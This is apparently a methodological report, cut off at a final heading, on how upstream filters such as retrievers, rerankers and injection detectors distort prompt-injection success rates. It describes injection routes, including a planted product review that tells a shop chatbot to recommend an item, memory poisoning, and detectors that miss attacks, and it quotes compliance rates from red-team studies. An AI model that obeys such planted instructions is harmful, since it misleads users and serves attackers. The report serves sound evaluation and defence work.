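# Measuring model compliance when an upstream filter selects the attacks

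## What do the success rates of a multi-stage attack evaluation count?

Many applications built on large language models filter their input before it reaches the model. For example, a search component picks a few documents out of thousands, and a classifier removes whatever looks dangerous. Security testers who attack such an application usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that did what the attacker wanted. An attack can fail because the model refused or because the attack never reached the model. Evaluations differ in whether they count attacks that never reached it as failures or exclude them from the rate.

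The choice of what to count matters most to someone who wants to know how the model behaves. If an earlier stage filters which attacks reach the model, the model's compliance rate (how often it follows an attack's instructions) depends partly on that stage.

### From a planted document to an obeyed instruction

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of doing its real task. The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates direct injection, where the user types the hostile instruction, from indirect injection, where the instruction sits in a document, web page or log that the system fetches. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common design, the system looks up documents for each question and automatically pastes them into the prompt, so the model may mistake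 a stranger's text for trusted context.

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that answers customers using manuals, old support tickets and product reviews. An attacker submits a review containing an instruction for the model to recommend the product whatever the customer asks. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes this route, in which the hostile text enters through a legitimate channel, possibly long before a customer with no part in the attack asks the question that retrieves it.

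The review can affect the model's answer only if it gets through several stages. The retriever scores every document for relevance to the customer's question and keeps the top few. Some systems add a reranker, which improves the order of those documents and shortens the list again. A classifier then scores each remaining document on how much it resembles an attack and drops any that score above a threshold. The operator sets the threshold, and a stricter one catches more attacks but also more innocent reviews. Anthropic describes the same trade-off for the classifiers that guard its own models. It says that widening the "safety margin" blocks more harmful requests along with more harmless ones, and it chose a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The documents that pass the classifier go into the context, the text the model reads before it answers, and only then can the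 model obey or ignore the review.

All the stages before the model, taken together, make up the upstream filter.

### Two indicators and three rates

Two yes-or-no variables describe the outcome of each attempted attack. S is 1 if the filter lets the attack through to the model (a passing attack) and 0 if the filter blocks it. Y is 1 if the model complies and 0 otherwise. In normal operation, a blocked attack always has Y = 0 because the model never receives it.

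Say a tester submits 1,000 hostile reviews, 200 pass the filter, and the model obeys 120 of those. The end-to-end success rate is the share of all attempted attacks that both pass and get compliance: 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. The conditional compliance rate is the share of passing attacks that get compliance: 120 out of 200, or 60%. The pass rate, 20%, connects them:

P(S = 1 and Y = 1) = P(S = 1) × P(Y = 1 given S = 1)

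With the numbers filled in, this is 200/1,000 times 120/200, where the 200 cancels only because the same 200 attacks appear in both fractions. If the pass rate comes from one set of attacks and the conditional rate from another, the product is a forecast that depends on further assumptions.

The third rate requires a separate experiment. Direct delivery means bypassing the filter and giving every attack to the model, so the tester also sees how the model responds to the blocked attacks. If the model obeys 360 of the 1,000 reviews, the direct-delivery compliance rate is 36%. The conditional rate is 24 percentage points higher, a difference called the selection gap in this report.

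*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the first two rates can differ in a real pipeline. It tests attacks that try to get a product recommended by a shopping assistant. The pipeline has a retriever that keeps ten products, a reranker that passes on five, and a language model that recommends three. The paper records a 0 or a 1 for each attack at each stage. The table converts the paper's percentages back into counts for three of its seven attack methods, each tried on 200 products with a keyword-based retriever. The instruction-override method adds a fixed text, while the other two use a second language model to refine the wording.

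| Attack method | Attempted | Retrieved | Reached the model | Recommended | Conditional rate | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 200 | 101 | 31 | 24 | 77% | 12% |
| TAP | 200 | 179 | 81 | 79 | 98% | 39.5% |
| CORE-Reason | 200 | 182 | 125 | 96 | 77% | 48% |

Instruction override and CORE-Reason have the same conditional rate, yet CORE-Reason succeeds four times as often end to end. TAP has the highest conditional rate but comes second to CORE-Reason in total successes. The 77% figure may also overstate compliance, because Y = 1 means only that the product's title appeared among the recommendations, which can happen without the model having obeyed anything. The model names three of the five products it sees, so random choice would include any given product 60% of the time.

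The same experiments show that "direct delivery" needs a precise description. Earlier work on these attacks used what Yin and colleagues call a frozen context, in which the tester places the attacked document in a fixed candidate list and skips retrieval. But in their main comparison the frozen-context runs still include the reranker, which let only 65% of the instruction-override documents reach the model. They also ran a version without the reranker, in which all ten candidates go straight to the model. This delivers every attack, but in a list of ten products, where the full pipeline would show the model five. In a separate test, the non-gradient attacks did worse with the model when they sat tenth in the list than when they sat sixth. A direct-delivery rate therefore applies to a particular placement among particular neighbours, and a tester has to state both.

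### Denominators in published metrics

By 2024, evaluators were already reporting separate success rates for different stages of an attack. *AgentPoison* (2024), which plants poisoned records in an AI agent's memory or knowledge base, used three. The first is the percentage of test instances in which every record the agent retrieves is poisoned. The second is the percentage of those instances in which the agent produces the target action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. The third is the percentage of all test instances that end in the final harm, such as a collision.

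The third rate is not the product of the first two, although the three resemble a pass rate, a conditional rate and an end-to-end rate. For a health-records agent in one configuration, the rates are 98.9%, 97.9% and 58.3%, while the product of the first two is 96.8%. The third metric counts harm, which does not always follow when the agent takes the target action. The third rate can also exceed the product, because harm may follow when only some of the retrieved records are poisoned, and such cases count as failures under the first metric.

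Three more recent studies measure the stages in sequence and calculate each rate only over the attacks that passed the previous stage. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) planted false facts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts that some systems search instead of documents. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied memory poisoning, in which hostile text leads an assistant to store a false note that affects later conversations. Both treat storing the note as a stage that an attack can fail.

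| Study | Name of the metric | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Attack Retrieved Ratio | Retrieval brings up planted facts that lead to the attacker's answer | All attacked questions |
| Zhao and colleagues | Attack Generated Ratio | The attacker's answer appears in the output | Questions where retrieval brought up such facts |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Injection Rate | The assistant stores the false memory | All injection samples |
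| Pulipaka and colleagues | Retrieval Rate | The memory comes up in a later conversation | Memories that the assistant stored |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Adversarial Usage Rate | The memory affects the assistant's behaviour | Later conversations where it came up |
| Dash and colleagues | Attack Success Rate | The agent stores the hostile instruction | All N test cases |
| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval Success Rate | The agent's later behaviour reflects the instruction | The N′ cases where the agent stored it |

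A success rate's name may not show which stage it measures. Dash and colleagues use "attack success" for passage through the first stage, which is closer to S than to Y, and "retrieval success" for a change in behaviour. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use "attack success rate" for the share of all evaluated cases in which a checking script finds the intended unsafe behaviour. Comparing the two attack success rates would therefore mean comparing the start of one chain with the end of another.

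Multiplying the two rates defined by Dash and colleagues gives the exact end-to-end rate, because the N′ cases in the second denominator are the successes of the first stage. Pulipaka and colleagues tested their stages separately because some models rarely store a poisoned memory. If they had followed only the cases that succeeded at each model's earlier stages, they would have had too few to measure the later stages, and the results would mostly have reflected failure at the first. They report the stage rates in their main results and the multiplied end-to-end rates in an appendix.

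Other evaluations divide by every run and sort the runs by outcome. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs under indirect prompt injection. Under one of its two judging methods, 5.6% of runs were full successes and 2.0% were partial successes. In another 21.6%, the hostile content reached the model, but the record of the run did not meet the criterion for even partial success. A single success rate would not distinguish these runs (S = 1, Y = 0) from those in which the attack never reached the model. Under the second judging method, the full success rate was similar (5.3%), but the partial success rate was 7.3% instead of 2.0%. Y therefore depends on the judge's rule as well as on the model, and changing that rule can affect a rate about as much as changing the denominator.

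### What a rate is an estimate of

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is meant to estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often lack a clear one. Their analogy is a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. The comparison would be invalid if one of those figures were actually two-year survival. They found a similar problem in a published comparison of attack methods, where one method was counted as successful if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the other was scored on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

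Their remedy is to state, before measuring, what counts as success, which distribution of attack goals the rate describes, and under what conditions the attacks run. For a pipeline, the filter belongs among the conditions. In one line, the estimand for deployed risk is

θ = P(S = 1 and Y = 1), over attacks drawn from a stated population D.

The direct-delivery rate is a different estimand, and writing it down takes the idea of a potential outcome: what would happen to the same attack under a stated condition, whether or not anyone ran that condition. Let Y(1) stand for what the model would do with an attack if the attack reached it. Every attack has a Y(1), including the ones that the filter blocked. The direct-delivery compliance rate is then

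P(Y(1) = 1), over all attacks in D.

For an attack that passes the filter, Y(1) is the logged Y, provided that direct delivery would put the attack in the same place in the same context as the filter does. The log contains no information about Y(1) for blocked attacks.

This is where identification comes in. A design identifies a quantity if unlimited data from that design, together with the stated assumptions, would fix the quantity's value. In symbols,

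θ is identified if θ = f(P), where P is the distribution of the data that the design yields.

Without the direct-delivery experiment, the tester has only the log of the 1,000 reviews, which shows that 200 passed the filter and the model complied with 120 of those. The direct-delivery rate could be 36%, if the model would have obeyed 240 of the 800 blocked reviews, or 12%, if it would have obeyed none of them. Both possibilities produce the same log, so even submitting ten million reviews would not distinguish them. The tester can estimate the end-to-end and conditional rates from the log, but estimating the direct-delivery rate requires either a different experiment or an assumption about the blocked attacks.

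### Which decision each rate serves

An operator estimating how much harm to expect from a system needs the end-to-end rate, measured on attacks like those the system will face. Someone choosing a model for use in many systems needs the direct-delivery rate, which measures how the model handles attacks that reach it, with every candidate tested on the same attacks. The two rates can differ widely for the same product. VentureBeat, drawing on Anthropic's system card of May 28, 2026, reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The first figure is useful for choosing a model, and the second for estimating the risk to a user of the finished product. Dividing the second by the first does not give the pass rate, because a safeguard may also act after the model has read the attack.

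An earlier Anthropic chart for its browser extension also shows each model alone, with old safeguards, and with improved ones. Anthropic gives the success rate as a percentage of "attacks encountered by each model". This states a denominator, which many evaluations don't, but it leaves unclear whether an attack that a safeguard stops early counts as encountered.

The conditional rate is useful for a narrower purpose, choosing a model to put behind a filter that is already fixed. Each candidate faces the same passing attacks, so its end-to-end rate is its conditional rate multiplied by the same pass rate, and both rates rank the models in the same order. This doesn't hold if the model helps to do the filtering. In the pipeline of Yin and colleagues, the language model Qwen3-8B is both the reranker and the model that answers, so replacing it would also change which attacks get through.

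The end-to-end rate, measured with the same model behind each filter, is a better basis for choosing a filter than the pass rate, which can mislead because it credits a filter for blocking attacks that the model would have ignored anyway. The comparison should also include the share of harmless documents that each filter blocks. In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 selected hostile documents entered the five search results that the model reads when there was no defence, and 21 did when the defence was in place. Even without the defence, the tests confirmed no case of the model obeying the instruction, though the judging left a few outputs unresolved, so *SearchInject* gives no estimate of a reduction in attack success. Testing whether the filter prevents any harm would require a model that obeys at least some of the 104 documents.

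## Why can the compliance rate change when the model has not?

The conditional compliance rate is an average over the attacks that pass the filter. When an operator replaces the filter, different attacks pass, and the average can change a lot even though the model responds to each attack as it did before.

### One model behind two filters

Suppose a tester has 1,000 attacks, 500 plainly worded and 500 disguised as ordinary text. Model A complies with 60% of the plain attacks it receives but only 10% of the disguised ones, perhaps because wording that hides an instruction from a classifier also makes the instruction less clear to the model. Under direct delivery, A complies with 300 plain attacks and 50 disguised ones, so its compliance rate is 35%.

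Filter 1 passes 10% of plain attacks and 80% of disguised ones. Filter 2 passes 10% of each. We assume for now that passing and compliance are independent within each type, so the model is as likely to comply with an attack that the filter passes as with one of the same type that it blocks.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Direct delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attacks that reach the model | 50 | 50 | 500 |
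| Disguised attacks that reach the model | 400 | 50 | 500 |
| Compliance with plain attacks | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Compliance with disguised attacks | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Rate among attacks that reach the model | 70/450 = 15.6% | 35/100 = 35% | 350/1,000 = 35% |
| End-to-end success rate | 7% | 3.5% | (no filter) |

Upgrading from filter 1 to filter 2 halves the end-to-end success rate but more than doubles the conditional compliance rate. Filter 2 stops just as many plain attacks as filter 1 and far more disguised ones. Disguised attacks, which model A usually ignores, made up 89% of what filter 1 let through, and filter 2 removes most of them. Someone who saw only the conditional rates might wrongly conclude that the model had become much easier to hijack.

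Behind filter 2, the conditional rate equals the direct-delivery rate because the filter passes the same share of each attack type, so the passing attacks have the same mix as the full set. The filter's strictness does not matter here, since a lax filter that passed 80% of each type would also give 35%.

The direct-delivery rate also depends on the mix of attacks that the tester collected. With 100 plain attacks and 900 disguised ones, A's direct-delivery rate would be 15%. In this example, only the rates for each type, 60% for plain attacks and 10% for disguised ones, stay the same when the filter or the collection changes.

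### The selection gap as a covariance

A short formula gives the selection gap for any filter. Let Y now stand for compliance under direct delivery, written Y(1) in the previous section, and assume as before that a passing attack gets the same response either way. The product YS equals 1 only when an attack passes and the model complies, so the conditional rate is E[YS] / P(S = 1), where E means the average over all attacks. Subtracting the direct-delivery rate, E[Y], gives

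selection gap = E[YS] / P(S = 1) − E[Y]

= (E[YS] − E[Y] × P(S = 1)) / P(S = 1)

= Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1).

The last step uses the definition of covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. For filter 1, E[YS] is 0.07, E[Y] is 0.35 and P(S = 1) is 0.45. The covariance is 0.07 − 0.35 × 0.45 = −0.0875, and dividing by 0.45 gives −19.4 percentage points, the difference between 15.6% and 35%.

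Since a probability can't be negative, the covariance alone sets the sign of the gap. An equivalent form makes the sign easier to interpret:

selection gap = P(S = 0) × (compliance rate among passing attacks − compliance rate among blocked attacks).

Filter 1 blocks 550 attacks, and A would have obeyed 280 of them, or 50.9%. The gap is therefore 0.55 × (15.6 − 50.9), which again comes to −19.4 points. The gap is negative whenever the filter mostly stops attacks that the model would have obeyed. This could happen with a classifier that looks for blunt commands, if the model also obeys blunt commands most readily. The gap is positive when the same property helps an attack at both stages. For example, text that closely matches a customer's question may rank high in the search results and also be more likely to make the model comply, because it appears relevant. If passing and compliance are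 uncorrelated, the gap is zero. The next section examines the evidence on which case is typical of real filters, though *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found little difference for two production detectors. Attacks succeeded 39–44% of the time among those the detectors missed and 37–46% among those they caught.

This second form also gives an upper limit on the gap. The two compliance rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so a filter that blocks 5% of attacks can't produce a gap of more than 5 points in either direction. A large gap requires a filter that blocks a large share of attacks, as most retrievers do.

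The identity is simple algebra and holds for any yes-or-no outcome and any yes-or-no selection rule. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derived it for a selection problem unrelated to attacks. To test whether a model's written reasoning really leads to its answer, researchers sometimes change one step of a problem and check whether the answer changes to match. Some score only the problems that the model originally answered correctly, which works like a filter. Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems for which a program can calculate the correct answer after any change, so they could score the model's response on every problem, including those it had first answered wrongly. Direct delivery similarly reveals the model's response to blocked attacks.

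In the main run, the model GLM-5.3 answered 515 of 1,000 problems correctly. It responded correctly to the change in 299 of those 515 problems (58.1%) and in 507 of all 1,000 (50.7%), so scoring only the correctly answered problems raised the result by 7.4 points. Three other models that made some errors had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the confidence intervals for the two smaller gaps included zero. These runs confirm that a selection gap of several points can occur in practice, but they all used arithmetic, so they are weak evidence of its size elsewhere.

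### Differences between types and within them

The covariance can be split into a part that comes from differences between types of attack and a part that arises inside each type. With T for the type, the law of total covariance states that

Cov(Y, S) = Cov(E[Y given T], E[S given T]) + E[Cov(Y, S given T)].

The between-type part of the covariance is negative when the types that pass most often are the ones the model obeys least. In the worked example, the within-type part is zero because passing and compliance are assumed to be independent within each type. The between-type part is therefore the whole covariance. It equals the average product of the two rates minus the product of their averages, which is (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) / 2 − 0.35 × 0.45 = −0.0875.

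That assumption could easily fail. Suppose the plain attacks that pass filter 1 are unusually well written, and A complies with 40 of the 50 instead of 30, while its rate over all 500 plain attacks stays at 60%. The covariance among plain attacks is then 40/500 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.02. The covariance among disguised attacks is zero, so averaging the two adds 0.01 to the total covariance, which becomes −0.0775. The gap shrinks to −17.2 points, and the conditional rate rises from 15.6% to 17.8%.

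A tester who knows the types and the share of each type that passes can remove the between-type differences by reweighting the passing attacks to match the original mix. Reweighting by type can't remove differences within a type.

Pan and Pan split their 7.4-point gap by the number of operations in each problem. On problems with one operation, GLM-5.3 answered 75% correctly and responded correctly to the change in 92%. With seven operations, the figures were 42% and 32%. Such differences between groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap, or about 3.1 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 27% to 69%. The other 4.2 points arose among problems with the same number of operations. Reweighting by the number of operations removed only 23% to 34% of the gap, depending on the method.

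Grouping the same records instead by how far the change moved the correct answer accounted for only 26.6% of the gap. The share therefore depends on the grouping and doesn't measure how much of the gap difficulty causes. Sorting attacks into plain and disguised is likely to have the same limitation, since two attacks with the same label can differ in many ways that affect both the filter and the model.

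### Associations that the filter creates

In the worked example, the type of an attack affects both whether it passes the filter and whether the model obeys it. Selection can also link two features that were unrelated before. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two coins and a bell that sounds whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins don't affect each other, but if the bell has sounded and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads. The bell is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Looking only at cases where a collider has a particular value can create an association between its causes, and the resulting error is called collider bias.

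Passing a filter is a collider when two features of an attack each help it pass. Suppose an attack can contain the keywords of the customer's question, be disguised, do both, or do neither, and a tester tries 1,000 attacks of each kind. The filter passes 10% of attacks with neither feature, 50% of those with one, and 90% of those with both. As before, model A complies with 60% of plain attacks and 10% of disguised ones, whether or not they contain the keywords.

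| Type of attack | Attempted | Passing | Compliance among passing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no keywords | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Disguised, no keywords | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Plain, with keywords | 1,000 | 500 | 300 |
| Disguised, with keywords | 1,000 | 900 | 90 |

Before the filter, half of the attacks with keywords and half of those without are disguised. Among passing attacks, 83% of those without keywords are disguised, compared with 64% of those with keywords, because an attack without keywords usually needed a disguise to get through. As a result, A obeys 27.9% of the passing attacks with keywords (390 of 1,400) and 18.3% of those without (110 of 600). A tester who studied only the passing attacks might wrongly report that keywords make the model more compliant. Under direct delivery, A would obey 35% of each group. The tester could also remove the error by comparing the two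 groups separately for plain and disguised attacks, but only if they had recorded which attacks were disguised.

Some filters do not have this effect. If a filter passed 10% of attacks with neither feature, 30% with only one and 90% with both, each feature would triple an attack's chance of passing, whether or not the other was present. Of the attacks that passed, 75% would be disguised, with or without keywords. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* examines this connection for medical studies, using a logarithmic scale so that effects that multiply can be added.

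The exception may matter for pipelines with several stages. If keywords affect only the retriever, a disguise affects only the classifier, and the stages' decisions are otherwise independent, then the probability of passing both stages is the product of the probabilities of passing each, so the two features stay unassociated among passing attacks. They may become associated when a single stage uses both features, as in *SearchInject*, whose filter computes one risk score from a page's relevance and its resemblance to an instruction.

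Even a small collider bias can mislead when the sample is large. Munafò and colleagues simulated a health study that recruits about 500,000 people from a population of nine million, in which a genetic score had no association with a health outcome. In some settings where the factors behind participation had strong effects, none of the 100 simulated confidence intervals included the true value of zero. In one of these settings, the average error was only 0.006 standard deviations, but the large sample made the intervals narrow enough to exclude zero. When the effects were weak, nearly all the intervals included it. They also found a possible real case in a British cohort, where a genetic score for smoking was associated with mothers' education in a selected subgroup but had no detectable association with it in the full sample. Running more attacks through the same filter likewise narrows the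 confidence interval without moving it towards the true value.

Pan and Pan describe a possible collider in their study. A model can reach a correct answer through its written reasoning or through a shortcut such as a hint in the problem, so keeping only correct answers could link the two. They detected no shortcuts in their main runs, but their detector would miss a model that relied on a correct hint without saying so. Those runs therefore don't show whether a collider contributed to the 7.4-point gap.

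### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the underlying quantities would support the claim, and measurement validity requires that the reported rates measure those quantities. Two conditional rates can fail conceptual coherence even when both evaluations use the same attacks, judge and definition of success. This is because the filter may let through a different set of attacks in each, depending on what else differs between the evaluations.

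| What differs | Do the same attacks pass? | What a difference in conditional rates reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The model, behind a fixed filter | Yes | The models' behaviour on the attacks that this filter passes |
| The filter | Usually not | The mix of passing attacks |
| The attack method | No | The methods' effects on the model, combined with which attacks from each method got through |
| The model, when it also searches or ranks | Usually not | The model's behaviour combined with what it lets itself see |

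As the previous section explained, comparing two models behind one filter is fair for the attacks that pass if the models play no part in the filtering. The result may not hold for other attacks. Suppose model B obeys 20% of plain attacks and 30% of disguised ones.

| Compliance rate | Behind filter 1 | Behind filter 2 | Direct delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15.6% | 35% | 35% |
| Model B | 28.9% | 25% | 25% |

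Model A looks safer than model B behind filter 1, but B looks safer when the attacks are delivered directly. Both rankings are correct for the attacks they cover. The models would tie if a third of the attacks reaching them were plain. A is safer when the share is lower than that, and B is safer when it is higher. Only 11% of the attacks that pass filter 1 are plain, compared with half of the full set.

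An operator committed to filter 1 should choose model A, because the end-to-end attack success rate is 7% with A and 13% with B. If the operator later installs filter 2, B becomes the better choice, with a rate of 2.5% against 3.5% for A. Improving the filter can therefore make an earlier choice of model wrong.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a formula that helps to judge how exposed a ranking is to such a reversal. Li's subject is benchmarks whose construction left out part of the population they are supposed to represent. Where whole test items are missing, the difference between two models over the full population is

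full difference = (1 − W) × difference on kept items + W × difference on excluded items,

where W is the excluded share. Behind filter 1, W is 0.55. A's compliance rate is 13.3 points lower than B's on the passing attacks and 29.1 points higher on the blocked ones, so the full difference is 0.45 × (−13.3) + 0.55 × 29.1, or 10 points, with A now the more compliant model.

The log contains W and the difference on passing attacks, which are enough to calculate how much the models' rates on blocked attacks would have to differ to reverse the ranking. Here the ranking reverses if A's rate on blocked attacks exceeds B's by more than 10.9 points, which can only be checked by testing both models on those attacks. If the filter had blocked 10% of attacks and left the same 13.3-point difference, A's rate would have to exceed B's by 120 points, which is impossible. The ranking would then hold without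 further testing, apart from sampling error.

Published results on real models suggest that changing the mix of attacks could reverse which model looks more vulnerable. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as search agents and counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the attacker's product or service. Attacks in which several seemingly independent pages supported the same claim succeeded on 32 of 44 queries with Gemini-3-Flash and on 20 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. Attacks in which the planted pages cited one another succeeded on 29 queries with Gemini-3-Flash and on 33 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. On these figures, Gemini-3-Flash looks more vulnerable if more than a quarter of the attacks are of the independent-looking kind, and less vulnerable if fewer are. A filter that caught independent-looking attacks better than the other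 kind could therefore reverse the ranking. The evidence is thin, though, because the models differ by only four queries on the second kind of attack.

It is unclear how often such reversals happen. Li found one reversal among 15 pairs of models after adding the excluded candidates back to a benchmark about relations between words. Those candidates made up 63% of the expanded set on average. The reversal disappeared under another common metric, and also when Li reweighted the excluded candidates to resemble the original ones. In a theoretical exercise, Pan and Pan compared a reference model with 39,999 hypothetical rivals. When reasoning without a shortcut almost never produced a correct answer, keeping only correct answers put a less faithful rival ahead in 41% of cases. The figure was 3.6% when such reasoning succeeded 5% of the time, and only three rivals came out ahead when it succeeded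 10% of the time. Reversals seem to need both fairly strong selection and models with different weaknesses, like A and B.

When two different filters are placed in front of the same model, a difference in conditional rates can come entirely from the change in the mix of attacks that get through, as in the first example. *SearchInject* shows how much a real filter can change that mix. It tested 300 hostile pages of each of four kinds behind a keyword-based retriever. Without a defence, 1,129 of the 1,200 pages reached the top ten results, and 20% of those were near-copies of genuine documents. With the defence, 190 pages got through, and 31% were near-copies. The share of pages with keywords stuffed into their titles fell from 27% to 13%. If a model were especially likely to obey instructions inside near-copies, its conditional rate could rise when the operator switched the defence on.

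The same problem affects any rate calculated only over runs in which some earlier event occurred. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) compares several sets of defences for AI agents and reports how often an agent finished its task harmlessly after a defence had refused one of its actions. Each set of defences refuses actions in different runs, so the paper treats this recovery rate as descriptive and warns against reading it as a causal benefit of refusal. In one configuration, the rate is based on only two runs. To separate a change in the model's behaviour from a change in the mix of attacks, a tester has to compare the same attacks under both conditions. The principal strata discussed later are meant for this purpose.

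Two attack methods tested in the same pipeline produce different texts, so they don't share a passing set even when they start from the same targets. Instruction override and CORE-Reason had equal conditional rates in the shopping-assistant tests, but this doesn't show that they are equally good at persuading the model. The few products that instruction override got through to the model may have been unusually easy or hard cases. The end-to-end rates are directly comparable because both count every attempted product.

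An agent that writes its own search queries partly determines which attacks reach it. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, searches unrelated to the attacker's topic return only clean results, so two agents given the same task can read different evidence. The researchers limit this effect by redirecting each task's first search to a query with planted results. Every agent that searches therefore sees the attack at least once, but how much clean material it also reads still depends on its later searches.

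*AdaSearch* (2025) shows that how often an agent searches can affect how safe it appears. The paper trains agents to search only when they need to. In its safety test, attacks succeeded in 76.7% of cases, against 91.7% for a comparison agent, but the AdaSearch agent searched in only 80% of cases and the comparison agent in 97%. If every success required a search, the success rates among cases with a search were about 96% and 95%. The lower overall rate benefits users, and the paper attributes it to reduced exposure, but it is not evidence that the agent resists hostile text better once it has read it.

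A similar problem arises in logs from live systems when a separate component decides which model gets which input. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a router that sends harder queries to a larger model. In a simple comparison of the logs, the larger model may look worse because it received harder queries.

Models can also affect a test before it is run, when developers use their outputs to decide which items to keep. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removed the questions that were easy for one model and then tested 18 models on the rest. The rankings changed depending on which model did the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filtering model did disproportionately badly. Some of the reordering may be noise,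 since many models scored only slightly above chance on the hardest sets.

Li used panels of models to filter a programming benchmark, removing the tasks that at least half of the panel solved. Including a model in the panel lowered its score by about 4.1 points when the panel had eight members and 0.4 points when it had 96. A collection of attacks that developers kept because they worked on model A would be biased against A in the same way, raising its compliance rate relative to that of a model that wasn't used in the selection.

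**The judge.** Even when two rates describe the same passing attacks, the comparison can fail on measurement validity. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected success rate equals

true positive rate × α + false positive rate × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Its errors fall differently, however, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a published test in which one judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

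They recommend checking the judge separately for each system and each attack method. With an upstream filter, it also makes sense to check the judge on each type of attack, because changing the filter can change the judge's overall error rate. Suppose a judge detects 90% of A's compliance with plain attacks but only 50% of its compliance with disguised ones, and has no false positives. It would then detect 67% of A's compliance behind filter 1 and 84% behind filter 2, so the reported conditional rates would be 10.4% instead of 15.6% behind filter 1, and 29.5% instead of 35% behind filter 2.

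## Do real filters pass the attacks that models are more likely to obey?

Some filters do, but others mostly pass attacks that the model would ignore. Only a few measurements have been published, and in one study, two filters in front of the same model differed in this way.

To measure the selection gap, a study must record both the filter's decision on each attack and the model's response when the attack is delivered directly. Most studies of filters record only the filter's decision. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, counts an attack as successful if the detector labels it benign, and by design it doesn't cover what the model does next. Its results can be used to compare detectors' misses and false alarms, but not to find a selection gap. Few studies record both. Three from 2025 and 2026 do so for models that obeyed a substantial share of the attacks, and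 a fourth has detector scores instead of decisions to pass or block.

### Three detectors and 210 injections

*Confidently Wrong* used 210 indirect injections, each an instruction added to the end of an email or a table. Sixty insert harmful content, either a scam or misinformation. The other 150, called hijacks, make the model do something other than its task, such as translating the text or replying in code. Three released detectors scored every document: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a separate dataset.

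The study then gave all 210 documents to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, and asked for a summary of each. The models had no other defence. The 7B model obeyed 41% of the injections and the 3B model 43%. The last column of the table is the difference in compliance multiplied by the share of attacks that the detector blocked, following the identity from the previous section.

| Detector | Model | Passing / blocked | Compliance, passing | Compliance, blocked | Difference (points) | Selection gap (points) |
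|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 7B | 143 / 67 | 38% | 46% | −8 | −3 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 3B | 143 / 67 | 43% | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M | 7B | 117 / 93 | 44% | 37% | +7 | +3 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M | 3B | 117 / 93 | 41% | 45% | −4 | −2 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 22M | 7B | 199 / 11 | 42% | 27% | +15 | +1 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 22M | 3B | 199 / 11 | 44% | 18% | +26 | +1 |

The paper concludes that the detectors pass working and failing attacks alike, because the confidence intervals for passing and blocked attacks overlap in every row. But overlapping intervals don't show that two rates are equal. In the first row, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from roughly −22 to +6 points, so ProtectAI-v2 could be much better at stopping attacks that work than attacks that fail, or slightly worse. For the 86M detector and the 7B model, the interval is about −6 to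 +20. With samples of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. The 22M detector's large differences are based on 11 blocked attacks, of which the 7B model obeyed three and the 3B model two.

The results constrain the gap more tightly than the difference. ProtectAI-v2 blocked only 32% of the attacks, so an interval of −22 to +6 points for the difference becomes about −7 to +2 for the gap. The same calculation keeps the gap within about 9 points for the 86M detector, and the 22M detector blocked too few attacks for the gap to exceed about 5 points. An estimate of the direct-delivery rate based on the passing attacks would probably have been wrong by less than 10 points. This is a weaker claim than "no selection", but the data support it.

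### A small gap made of large differences

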